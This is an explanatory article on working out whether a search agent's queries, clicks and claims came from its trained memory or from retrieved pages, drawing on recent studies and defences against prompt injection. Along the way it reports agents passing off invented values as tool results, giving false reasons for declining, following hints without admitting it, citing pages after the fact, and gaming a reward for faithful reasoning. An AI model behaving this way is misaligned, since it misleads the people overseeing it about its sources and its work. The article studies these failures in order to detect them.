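# Attributing a tool-using agent's actions to internal knowledge or retrieved content

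## What it means for an action to come from memory or from a page

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by repeatedly picking a tool and reading what it returns, until it eventually writes an answer. If one of the tools is a web search, the model can draw on both the information training left in its weights and the text its searches have returned. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) calls these parametric knowledge and contextual knowledge. Parametric knowledge is also called memory, and text that a tool has fetched is also called retrieved content.

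Source attribution means determining whether an agent's action came from its internal knowledge or from retrieved content. This is difficult because the output often looks the same either way. For example, an agent that is asked for the capital of Germany and finds a page on the subject will answer "Berlin" with a link. It would write the same answer whether it took the name from the page or knew it from training and then looked for a page to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses this example and calls attaching a source after the fact post-rationalization.

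### The loop and what comes out of it

The loop fits in three lines, which Xu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *RAVine*, set out for agents that search a fixed collection of web pages:

(τₜ, pₜ) = M(q, Hₜ₋₁)

oₜ = τₜ(pₜ)

Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ ∪ {(τₜ, pₜ, oₜ)}

Here q is the user's question, M the model and H the history so far. At step t the model names a tool τ and writes its parameters p, the tool returns an output o, and all three are added to the history. The tools are search, which takes a query and returns a list of pages, and fetch, which takes a web address and returns the page's text. Because the history accumulates, a page retrieved at step 2 can still affect step 9. In most agents the history also includes the model's own reasoning, so a guess the model writes down from memory can affect later steps just as a retrieved page can.

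Four kinds of output need attributing: search queries, clicks, claims and citations. Any word in a search query may come from the question, an earlier page or memory. A click is a fetch call on an address, which the model can take from a result list or write itself. In tests by Xu and colleagues, 36.8% of a small Llama model's fetch calls failed because the address was invented or miscopied, and 58.2% did when the model had a longer context. A claim is a statement in the final answer. A citation links a claim to a page, and it needs separate treatment because the agent can cite a page that was not the source of the claim.

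### Weights, context and why an overseer cares

A model holds the text in its context as temporary internal states, which leave its weights unchanged. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, these states are the key and value vectors that the model computes for each token it reads and uses when it writes later tokens, as *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) explains. Knowledge from training is stored in the weights and is present in every run. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, describes this parametric memory as often less transparent than external memory and harder to edit safely. An operator can delete a line from a retrieved page and run the agent again, but can't delete a fact from the weights this way.

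A model uses its weights and the retrieved text in the same computation. It needs its weights even to read the text, so in a trivial sense every action comes from the weights. The narrower, useful question is where the specific content of an action came from, such as the name in a query or the figure in a claim.

Whether an action came from memory or from a page matters to anyone responsible for an agent because the two sources fail differently. Memory goes stale because training stops at some date. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) warns that retrieved documents can be stale too, as well as irrelevant, incomplete or adversarial. Augenstein reports that in question-answering experiments, altered context swayed models more easily on facts that never change than on facts that change regularly. This is roughly the opposite of what one might hope, which is that models would rely on memory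 for stable facts and on pages for changing ones.

Some answers only look researched. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of whether search agents search or merely verify, found that one model, without tools, answered 44.5% of the questions in a well-known web-browsing benchmark when given four attempts at each. Xu and colleagues found that when some models wrote long reports, runs in which no search had returned a relevant page earned more than half of the credit for completeness. The searches and links that readers take as evidence of research are weak evidence in such cases.

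Getting the source wrong also leads to the wrong repair. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that operators may retrain a model when they should have quarantined a poisoned store of text, or blame a user's instruction when the decisive input was untrusted data from a tool.

### Four questions that people run together

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent that had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search returned a passage that named Linda Lingle as the sixth governor but did not give her party. The agent put her name into its next query and found the party. Whether the answer "came from" the first passage depends on which of four questions one is asking.

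One is origin, meaning where the content first appeared in the record. The name Lingle first appears in a retrieved passage, so the query that uses it is retrieval-originated, in the terms of *LiveBrowseComp*. If the name had appeared first in the model's own reasoning, the query would be model-originated. Anyone with the full record can check origin, because it depends only on the order of the text. If a name appears in the reasoning before any page has mentioned it, the agent can't have copied it from a page, but a name that appears first on a page may already have been in memory.

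A page supports a claim if it states or implies the claim. One can check this without knowing anything about the agent. The first Lingle passage does not support any claim about a party, and a person checking citations would be right to reject it as a source for one.

Yet that passage caused the search that succeeded. A page causes an action if the action would have been different had the page been different. Cause and support can each occur without the other. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe support without cause. If the agent has already read that Lingle was a Republican and then retrieves another passage with the same fact, the later passage fully supports the claim, but deleting it changes nothing. Wallat and colleagues use the term "citation faithfulness" only when the cited page both supports the claim and influenced it.

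Finally, the agent's own account of its sources is also model output and needs checking like any other. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced a model to call a tool that returned nothing usable. The questions concerned fictional bank accounts, stock levels and patients, so memory could not help either. Under an ordinary deployment-style prompt, 14.10% of responses were dishonest, either presenting an invented or garbled value as the tool's answer or declining and giving a false reason. The rate was zero when the tool openly reported an error and 45.3% when it reported success but blacked out the value. So an agent can present a figure as retrieved when it was neither retrieved nor remembered as a fact. Omissions are also common. *MemToC* (2026) examined 120 responses in which a tool's output contradicted the model's own earlier answer, and none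 mentioned the disagreement. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has documented a related case in which a model misreported the number a tool had returned.

### A causal definition

Of the four, cause is the one that "the agent relied on this page" seems to assert, and it has a simple definition. Let a be the action, x the task together with everything in the history up to that point, and r the retrieved content in question. Let r′ be a replacement for r, either neutral or altered. Then

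reliance of a on r = P(a | x, r) − P(a | x, r′)

The definition uses probabilities because a language model usually samples its output, so the same agent in the same state may act differently twice. One can estimate the two terms by running the agent many times with r and many times with r′, and counting how often a occurs. A difference near zero means that the page, compared with this replacement, had little effect on the probability of the action. The difference is negative when the page made the action less likely.

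The notation leaves open how finely to describe a and which page to use as r′. The exact wording of a query varies from run to run in ways that don't matter, so "the query contains the name Lingle" is a better candidate for a than the full string. The choice of r′ matters more. A blank or irrelevant page shows what the agent would have done without the information, while a page with a different answer shows whether the agent goes along with whatever it reads. As the worked example below shows, these two comparisons can give very different numbers for the same page.

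The result also applies only to one agent at one moment. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues define their own measure as a function of the document, the agent and the agent's state, since two models may use the same text differently.

### Why memory has no matching test

By analogy, reliance on memory would be the probability of the action with the model's actual weights minus its probability with weights that lack one fact and are otherwise identical. Such weights are hard to produce for ordinary models, which spread their facts across many parameters that also do other work. Removing a single fact is easier in some unusual designs. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a language model that keeps its facts in an external store, so deleting an entry removes the fact.

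Unlearning methods try to make a trained model forget, but they do not cleanly delete what it knows. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) notes that a model that no longer recalls a fact directly can often reconstruct it from related facts. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) says that further training may change how a model retrieves knowledge without removing the knowledge, so that a rephrased question brings it back. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal states before and after unlearning and found that they remained very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only near the output.

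Tracing a prediction back to particular weights or training examples is not an easy alternative. Augenstein describes such methods as resource-intensive and possible only with full access to the model. Methods for finding influential training examples and methods for finding influential neurons also gave different explanations of the same predictions.

So people use proxies, most commonly P(a | x) with all tools removed. If the agent still gives the right answer, retrieval can't be the reason. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) used this test to choose a model for writing up other agents' findings. Without retrieval, DeepSeek matched the reference answer exactly on 36.65% of the questions and Qwen3-32B on 18.58%. The study chose Qwen3-32B because its correct answers were more likely to reflect the evidence supplied. A rougher proxy is to change the subject matter. In *The Library Theorem* (2026),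 a model looked things up reliably when the pages held random strings or numbers, which it could not have known. With encyclopedia text, accuracy collapsed in the larger collections as the model began to answer from memory.

A no-tools score shows whether a model could answer from memory, but not whether it did so when a page was also present. The score can also underestimate what the model has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that leading models could reproduce 95–98% of a set of Wikipedia facts when given the text that originally preceded them, but failed to recall 25–33% of the facts under ordinary questioning without a reasoning step. With reasoning on, the models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. P(a | x) therefore depends on both the model and how it is questioned.

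### A worked example

Suppose an agent with no tools answers a factual question correctly with probability 0.80. The probability rises to 0.95 if the agent is given a page that confirms the correct answer, and falls to 0.10 if the page contradicts it.

Whether the answer seems to come from the page depends on the comparison. Compared with having no tools, the confirming page adds 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15, which suggests the agent already knew the answer. Compared with the contradicting page, reliance is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, which suggests the agent follows the page. Both can be true of the same agent, so a better experiment isn't needed to choose between them.

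Both are true, mostly of the same runs. Suppose we could take 100 runs with the confirming page and replay each one with the same random draws, once with no tools and once with the contradicting page. The agent is right in 95 of the original runs. It is right in 80 of the no-tools replays, so at least 75 of the 95 would have been right without the page. It is right in only 10 of the replays with the contradicting page, so at least 85 of the 95 would have been wrong with that page. These two groups must share at least 65 runs, in which the agent had the answer in memory but would have given it up if the page had contradicted it.

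This is close to what philosophers call overdetermination, where two causes are present and each would have sufficed alone. Memory would have sufficed in those 65 runs, since the agent reached the answer without tools. We can only infer that the page would have sufficed too. If a wrong page can make the agent abandon an answer it has in memory, a correct page could presumably supply an answer it lacks. But the 0.10 might mean that the wrong page confused the agent, not that the agent adopted the page's answer. To tell which, one would need to check whether the agent's wrong answers matched the page's.

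Overdetermination is a problem for any test that removes one source at a time, because the remaining source can still produce the same action. The same problem arises when two pages contain the same fact. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that diagnose faults in data systems, hid pieces of relevant evidence when the agent first reached them, and the diagnosis changed in only a modest share of cases. *DataTrace* offers redundant evidence as one possible explanation but has not verified it. Memory, other pages and lucky guessing could each produce the same low rate of change.

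An action can depend on both memory and a page, in different ways. An agent may recall a likely answer, search for it by name, and commit to it only after finding a page that agrees. The answer and the query came from memory, but the page made the agent confident enough to commit. If the agent would have dropped the guess after seeing a blank page, then its final claim relied on the page, even though the page gave it no new information. *LiveBrowseComp* argues that much apparent searching follows this pattern.

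Text in the context can also affect what a model recalls from memory. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) took the related facts that a model had listed while reasoning about a question, removed statements that gave the answer away, and gave the list back to the model with reasoning switched off. The list recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, because the related facts made the right answer easier to recall. Those facts came from the model itself, but a web page could plausibly have the same effect. The agent would then make a claim that the page doesn't contain, but that the agent would have been less likely to make without the page.

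## Tracing searches, clicks and claims through the agent's record

The easiest way to find the source of an agent's action is to look up where the action's content first appeared in the trajectory, the full record of a run from the prompt to the final answer. The lookup requires no access to the model's weights and no second run. It shows where the content originated. It is weaker evidence of what caused the action, though people tend to read it as showing that too.

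### Labelling by first appearance

Suppose an agent is working on the question about the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. It makes two searches, opens a page and writes an answer with two claims.

| Action | Key information | First appearance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for "sixth governor of Hawaii" | sixth governor, Hawaii | the question | task |
| Searches for "Linda Lingle political party" | Linda Lingle | results of the first search | tool result |
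| Opens an encyclopedia article on Lingle | the article's address | the fetch call itself | model |
| Claims that Lingle was a Republican | Republican | the article | tool result |
| Claims that she first won the office in 2002 | 2002 | the answer itself | model |

Producing such a table takes four steps.

1. Save everything the model received and wrote, in order: instructions, question, reasoning, tool calls with their parameters, unedited tool results, and answer.
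2. For each query, opened address and claim, write down the key information, meaning the part that would make it a different action if it changed. This is usually a name, a date, a figure or a distinctive phrase.
3. Search the record from the beginning for the earliest place where that information occurs.
4. Label the information by that place: the task, a tool result, or the model's own writing.

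A query can mix information from different sources. In "Linda Lingle political party", the name comes from a search result and the rest from the question. So it is better to label each piece of information separately, and to describe the query by whatever is new in it.

How well an agent's actions can be labelled depends on the record. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an ordinary log often puts a tool call, its arguments and its result in one entry. Anyone labelling the entry has to split it, because the model wrote the arguments and the tool returned the result. The researchers also found no mention of protection against later changes in the descriptions of the logging systems they reviewed, so anyone using a log has to trust whoever keeps it not to have altered it.

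Missing reasoning causes more trouble in practice, because many leading commercial models return only a summary of their reasoning. If the model guessed Lingle's name before searching but the summary left out the guess, the name will seem to have come from the first search.

### When two pieces of text count as the same

Finding where information first appears requires a rule for what counts as a match. Exact text matching takes little compute and anyone can repeat it, but it misses "Gov. Lingle" when the query has "Linda Lingle". Entity matching avoids this by first converting names, dates and amounts to a standard form. It can confuse two people who share a name, though this is a smaller problem, and it can't match information that isn't an entity, such as a description of an event.

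A second language model can judge whether an earlier passage contains the same information in other words. This method handles paraphrase best, but the judge may rely on its own internal knowledge. For example, a judge that has learned who Hawaii's sixth governor was may decide that the question already contained Lingle's name. One safeguard is to require the judge to quote the passage it relies on, then check the quotation by exact match.

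These methods can also be combined. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a program that examines finished trajectories to determine whether untrusted text reached a sensitive tool call. It starts with the check that is most precise and takes the least compute. It adds a random string to each tool result and looks for that string in later calls. Finding the string is nearly conclusive evidence of copying, but its absence means little because an agent that takes one name from a page will usually leave the string behind.

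NeuroTaint next measures shared wording:

overlap = |LCS(source, call)| / min(|source|, |call|)

The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts is the longest series of words or characters that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose a page contains "Linda", "Lingle" and later "party", but not "political". Counted in words, its overlap with the query "Linda Lingle political party" is 3/4, although "party" came from the question. Counting characters would be worse, because almost any long page contains the letters of a short query in order. For search queries, it is better to count words, after removing those that appear in the question.

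If the wording doesn't match, NeuroTaint compares meanings. It converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how closely the two lists align. It then repeats the comparison on a few sentences of the page at a time, since one relevant sentence barely affects the embedding of a long page. This works well for finding rewritten instructions, the task Cai and colleagues had in mind, but less well for separating memory from retrieval. A query about Lingle will resemble any page on Hawaiian politics, even if the page never names her and the model supplied the name from memory.

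### Inferences, typed addresses and summaries

Some claims appear on no page because the agent worked them out. If one page gives the year a governor took office and another gives the year she left, the agent may write that she served for eight years. Labeling this claim by first appearance would misleadingly attribute it to the model. Wang and colleagues have a separate relation, "derive", for content that someone produced by transforming other content, whether or not the transformation was correct. This relation is easy to apply too freely, because with enough pages one can find some route to almost any true claim. A reasonable rule is to call a claim derived only if the agent's reasoning shows the steps, and otherwise to record the pages as possible contributors.

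To trace an address the agent opened, one compares it with every address in earlier search results and every link on earlier pages. If it isn't there, the model either remembered it or guessed it from the usual pattern of the site's addresses, and the record rarely shows which. The text on the page is still retrieved content, so the choice of page and the claims taken from it need separate labels.

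Summaries make it harder to trace where a fact came from. In long runs, some agents replace older text with a summary to save space. A fact in the summary may have come from a page, or the model may have added it while summarizing. Some tools introduce the same ambiguity. In the live-web tests in *LiveBrowseComp*, the tool for opening pages returned a summary of the content focused on a goal that the agent had specified. The record must therefore include the original pages, to show where a fact came from, and the exact context at each step, to show what text was still available to the model.

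While it runs, an agent can also record what it observed separately from what it produced. *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) added a layer to a research agent that stores the agent's findings as a graph. One class of entries holds the sources and evidence the agent observed, and another holds the claims, hypotheses and plans it produced. The model that predicts changes to the graph may refer to observed entries but may create or modify only the agent's own. When a claim fails, the system marks it as retracted and leaves it in the log. The layer added 6.5% to the input tokens and 14% to the running time. The record can be incomplete or wrong, because the system builds the graph automatically with a language model, which can miss a dependency or misread a source.

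### What the labels showed for search agents

*LiveBrowseComp* applied first-appearance labels to agents searching BrowseComp-Plus, a fixed library where the documents supporting each answer are known in advance. For every model, more than half of the queries were model-originated. That share grew to more than 60% in later rounds.

The study also measured how often agents used a supporting document after retrieving it. It counted a document as used if its evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate was 24.7% for GLM-5.1, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5, 31.5% for Kimi-K2.5 and 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents mostly search for support for their own guesses and often fail to change course in response to evidence. Its experiments without tools and without supporting documents are consistent with this conclusion.

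The general direction is plausible, but the percentages depend on choices that the study doesn't fully describe. It doesn't explain how it matched information or whether anyone checked the labels. It also defines only two labels, and a query that rewords a clue in the question fits neither. This matters because the benchmark's questions consist largely of clues.

Counting queries may also exaggerate the role of memory. According to the study, agents often just rephrase the query after a failed search. If an agent tries one guess in six wordings and follows four leads from pages with one query each, six of its ten queries (60%) are model-originated, but only one of its five ideas (20%) came from the model. Such repetition could account for some of the rise in later rounds.

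The figures for evidence use could be too low or too high. A page would count as unused if it influenced the next query without being mentioned in the reasoning, or if the agent came back to it ten rounds later. But an agent that already knew a fact and repeated it after reading it on a page would count as having used that page.

### What a first appearance rules out

Even when a name appears in the model's reasoning before it appears on any page, which rules out copying, earlier pages may have led the agent to it. They may have ruled out the other candidates, or supplied related facts that made the name easier to recall, as in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues. A page can also change what an agent does without contributing any words. For example, a notice that an article is out of date might prompt a new search in which every word comes from the question.

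Cai and colleagues call this last kind of effect implicit control influence, and no form of text matching can find it. When matching fails, NeuroTaint replaces the page with a neutral placeholder and prompts a language model to predict whether the agent would still have made the call. The model also rates its own confidence in the prediction. Testing the prediction requires running the agent again.

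Content that first appears in the agent's reasoning can be attributed to memory most safely at the start of a run. Before the first tool result arrives, anything that is not in the task must come from the model. Each later round adds retrieved text that could have influenced the reasoning, so first appearance there becomes weaker evidence of memory. In *LiveBrowseComp*, the share of queries labeled model-originated was highest in the later rounds, where that label is the least reliable evidence of memory.

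A tool-result label has a similar weakness, since the model may already have known the name and might have searched for it next anyway. Wang and colleagues leave time order out of their list of relations because one step can follow another without depending on it. They say that showing dependence requires replaying the run, removing something from it, or tracking the flow of information directly. First-appearance labels are still useful for deciding which actions are worth this extra work.

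### Tagging data before the agent reads it

A system can track the flow directly by tagging each piece of data with its source on entry and carrying the tag along. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, do this to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping an agent will follow them. Both use information-flow control, a computer security method that labels data and restricts where it may go.

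Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain how FIDES assigns the labels. Every message, tool result and tool argument has one, and a tool result can have a separate label for each field. The simplest scheme has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and anything that draws on both is untrusted:

T ⊔ U = U

A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written the data. Combining two pieces of data then combines the lists:

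{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

If the lists contain web pages instead of people, the label records possible sources. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as a component of the company's Agent Framework, so developers can now use the simpler kind of label without implementing it themselves.

The precision disappears when a language model reads several tagged texts and writes a new one. FIDES cannot determine which texts the model used, so it gives the output the combined label of all of them. If an agent has read the question and twenty pages, its next query gets a label with 21 sources. The label is the same whether a name in the query came from one page, several pages, or the model's training. FIDES treats the model as trusted and does not list the model's weights as a source.

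A combined label therefore lists every page that could have contributed to the query through the agent's context, but any one of them may have contributed everything or nothing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organizations, describes separating sources inside a model as an unsolved research problem, because language models mix all their inputs.

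Tags remain exact for text that the model passes on without reading. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send the top three emails in a mailbox to a colleague on Slack. The planner, the part of the system that chooses tool calls, has the emails fetched into a variable and then calls the messaging tool to send the variable's contents. The message text certainly came from the emails, and they could not have influenced the decision to send it, because the planner's model never saw them. This is firmer evidence about cause than searching a finished record can provide. If a browsing agent wrote a query while all page text was still in variables, the query would have come from the task and the model's memory.

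In most browsing, though, the agent has to read one page to know what to look for next. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares how CaMeL and FIDES handle this. In CaMeL, the plan cannot depend on what tools return during the run. In FIDES, the planner can read a variable's contents, but everything it does afterwards takes on the variable's label. The paper reports that such defences reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks with planted attacks.

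In FIDES's intermediate option, a separate model without tools reads the page and returns an answer in a fixed format, which limits how much information reaches the planner. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among four options at most two. Such answers can't give the planner an unfamiliar name, but one bit is enough to confirm a name the planner had already guessed. *LiveBrowseComp* suggests that much of what search agents do is confirm guesses.

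Costa and colleagues also mention a method by Siddiqui and colleagues for narrowing a combined label. It estimates which messages influenced a response, then has the model generate a new response with only those messages in its context. The shorter label is accurate for the new response because the model did not see the other messages, but the original response may have had other sources. The method also does not clarify what the model's memory contributed.

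Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with FIDES on 400 scenarios in which untrusted text either did or did not reach a sensitive tool call. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES 0.522 on F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The setup favours NeuroTaint because its developers built the scenarios and labelled each one by the influence it was designed to contain. FIDES treats any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as a reason for caution. This makes sense for blocking attacks, but when used for attribution it produces a false alarm whenever an agent reads a harmless page and then writes a report.

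### The agent's own account

Reasoning text often includes statements about sources, such as "the search results confirm that she was a Republican". Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways a link between a source and an action can enter the record: the software running the agent can log it, a person or model can infer it afterwards, or the agent can declare it. They consider declared links the weakest, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on one it never mentions.

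Hint experiments test such accounts by adding an influence that the experimenter controls. The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the change, and the experimenter can check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that models often followed a hint without mentioning it. Replications in 2026 found that newer models still follow hints, though less often when the hint is wrong, and that they acknowledge wrong hints more readily than correct ones.

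The models were less likely to acknowledge correct hints than incorrect ones, which makes a browsing agent harder to oversee. If most of the pages it reads are accurate, most of its influences resemble the correct hints. Part of the difference may be harmless, because a model that receives a correct hint may also work out the answer independently. The measured rates also depend heavily on which model judges the reasoning, and two judges gave quite different verdicts on the same transcripts.

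In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared each piece of a search agent's reasoning with what came before and after it, and scored three links. Think-Search faithfulness is the share of queries that follow from the reasoning just before them. Information-Think faithfulness is the share of reasoning passages that make proper use of the results just retrieved. Think-Answer faithfulness is the share of final answers that the last piece of reasoning supports. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the first two links and a text match to check the answers. The scores below are for small agents on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions.

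| Agent | Correct answers | Think-Search | Information-Think | Think-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.480 | 0.935 | 0.685 | 0.808 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 0.488 | 0.906 | 0.241 | 0.032 |
| ReSearch | 0.396 | 0.869 | 0.707 | 0.877 |
| DeSA | 0.468 | 0.627 | 0.255 | 0.575 |

Queries mostly matched the reasoning before them. The link from results to reasoning was weaker. Its score fell to 0.564 for Search-R1 and 0.160 for DeSA on HotpotQA, where questions require several steps.

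The most informative case is the version of Search-R1 trained with a format reward, an extra reward for correctly structured output. After a search, it often issued its next query without discussing the documents. It still answered 48.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 13.4% for a model in the same study that answered without search. Training may explain some of the gap, but the retrieved text very likely explains much of it. If so, the agent was using pages that its reasoning hardly mentioned, and someone who labelled its claims from the reasoning alone would have attributed far too many of them to memory.

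A high score shows that two texts are consistent, but not that one caused the other. An agent could reach an answer from memory and then accurately summarise a page that agrees with it. The judging is also imperfect. One of the researchers hand-labelled 100 examples of the link from results to reasoning, and an earlier Claude model agreed with 85% of the labels.

Zhou and colleagues then used the scores as a training signal in a method called VERITAS. Rewarding Search-R1 for reasoning that used its search results raised Information-Think faithfulness from 0.608 to 0.697, averaged over seven question sets, and the share of correct answers from 0.431 to 0.447. When the reward applied from the beginning of training, faithfulness rose further, to 0.766, but the share of correct answers reached only 0.433. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to game the reward. When training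 rewards an agent for appearing to use its sources, its reasoning text is weaker evidence that it used them.

Claims about tool use are easier to check than claims about influence. If an agent writes that it ran a search, opened a page or executed some code, a complete log will show whether it made the call. If the call is missing, the claim is false, however detailed the agent's description of the result. If the call is there, a reviewer still needs to compare the reported value with the logged one, since Sethi and colleagues found that agents sometimes attribute to a tool a figure that it never returned. A matching call and value establish that the agent had the information in its context when it acted, but not that it would have acted differently without it.

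## Testing what the agent can answer without its evidence

The simplest way to find out whether an agent needed a page is to remove the search tool and ask the question again. An experimenter can also leave the tool working and delete only the documents that support the answer, or write new questions whose answers the model can't have learned.

### The closed-book test

A closed-book test puts a question to the model with all tools removed and compares its answer with a reference answer. Because answers vary, the model usually gets several attempts. The most common score is then pass@k, the share of questions that the model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. Another score, avg@k, is the average share of attempts that are correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of passing is

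pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that always answered the same 44.5% of the questions correctly and never the rest would have a pass@4 of 44.5%. A model with a 13.7% chance of answering each question correctly in each run would have the same pass@4, although any single run would usually fail. Avg@k is therefore the better guide to how often memory could explain one run.

A test meant to rule out memory should allow many attempts, since a single success shows that the model can reach the answer. *SearchArt* (2026), a method for generating training tasks for search agents, passes a question to the next stage only if a model without tools fails on every attempt.

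Even repeated failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared what models encode internally with what they express, and found cases where a model knew an answer perfectly but was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling.

The closed-book run also has to use the same reasoning setting as the agent. Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning raised pass@k even when k was large, so extra attempts do not make up for switching it off. Small changes to the prompt also have an effect. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" raised one model's closed-book scores by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two standard question sets. If reasoning is weaker in the closed-book run than in the run with tools, the agent will look more dependent on the pages it retrieves than it is.

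Instructions about guessing can matter more. Requiring a best guess tests what the model can produce from memory, while allowing it to say "I don't know" tests what it will assert when it has the option not to answer. Either is reasonable to measure, but the run with tools needs the same instruction, or the comparison will mix the effects of the pages and the prompt.

A correct closed-book answer shows only that the model could have known the answer or worked it out from clues in the question, not that it used memory when it had pages to read. It is also little evidence of what the model knows about the steps in between, since an agent may know the final answer but none of the facts that lead to it, or know those facts but not the answer.

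Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Search*, tested models' memory one fact at a time. Their benchmark, WebDetective, has 200 questions and a copy of Wikipedia in which each name on the path to the answer stays hidden until the agent opens the page before it. One question asks who the footballer Kane Cornes's father is. The path runs from Kane to his brother Chad, to Chad's stepmother Nicole, to her husband Graham. If the agent skips a page, the researchers ask the model only for the missing fact, for example by having it complete "Kane Cornes has brother". The hidden names make this better evidence than an ordinary closed-book test. An agent that names Graham without opening Nicole's page can't have copied the name from the encyclopedia, so it must have remembered or inferred it.

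### Scores without search

*LiveBrowseComp* tested six models closed-book on four benchmarks: BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check; its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH; GAIA, which has general assistant tasks; and Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions. Across the 24 model-benchmark pairs, pass@4 averaged 38.9% and ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%, which Kimi K2.6 scored on BrowseComp-ZH. The highest score on BrowseComp was MiniMax M2.5's 44.5%.

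Search added only 5.8 to 9.0 points for three of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, which is unsurprising because that benchmark tests expert knowledge and reasoning. The BrowseComp results are more troubling, because people use that benchmark to compare how well agents search. With tools, MiniMax M2.5 scored 73.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 69.8%, so they appear to search about equally well. Without tools, they scored 44.5% and 20.4%. By these figures, memory could account for up to 61% of MiniMax's successes with tools and up to 29% of DeepSeek's.

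The researchers switched off DeepSeek's reasoning for the closed-book test but let several other models reason at length. DeepSeek's closed-book score of 20.4% is therefore probably too low, and some of its 49.4-point gain with tools may have come from reasoning.

### Removing only the supporting documents

A closed-book test removes searching as well as the evidence. Removing only the evidence requires a document collection in which the supporting documents have already been identified. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built one in *BrowseComp-Plus*, with 830 BrowseComp questions and 100,195 web documents. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer and asked it for pages that supported each clue. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages, marking the passages that justified each clue, and searching for replacements where the evidence was insufficient.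 The average question has 6.1 evidence documents, including 2.9 "gold" documents that contain or imply the final answer.

The rest of the library is mainly distractors, or "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't lead to the answer. To collect them, the researchers had another model split each question into about seven simpler queries, then added the pages that Google returned. The supporting documents are nearly always enough to answer the question. GPT-4.1 answered 93.49% of the questions when it received all the supporting documents at once, compared with 14.58% when it had to find them with a keyword search engine.

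*LiveBrowseComp* ran a blocked-evidence test by deleting every evidence and gold document from this library. Agents could still search, but they found only irrelevant pages and hard negatives. All six models did worse than they had with no tools.

| Model | Closed-book pass@4 (%) | Evidence-blocked pass@4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
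| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Some unlabelled supporting pages may have remained among the hard negatives, but they would have raised the blocked scores, so they can't explain the fall.

### What the fall means

The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm guesses from memory. In their view, a robust agent would discount uninformative results and keep a plausible answer when it found no support, but these agents gave up answers they could have given correctly. The study's search records also show that a high share of queries originated with the model, which fits this account.

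But guessing and checking is a legitimate way to search. A BrowseComp question describes its target by several obscure attributes, and thinking of a candidate and testing it against them is often quicker than assembling candidates from web pages. Song and colleagues give agents credit for combining memory and search in this way. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on BrowseComp-Plus and found that their styles ranged from trying many directions to settling on a candidate and verifying it. Success depended on whether the queries reached the evidence, not on the agent's style.

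The fall can reflect well on the agents. An agent that only recited what it remembered would have scored about the same in both conditions. These agents scored 20 points lower, so what they read, or failed to find, affected their answers. Someone overseeing a research agent might want it to withhold an answer that twenty searches had failed to support. The scores don't separate withheld answers from confident errors, because the judge marks any response without a definite answer as incorrect.

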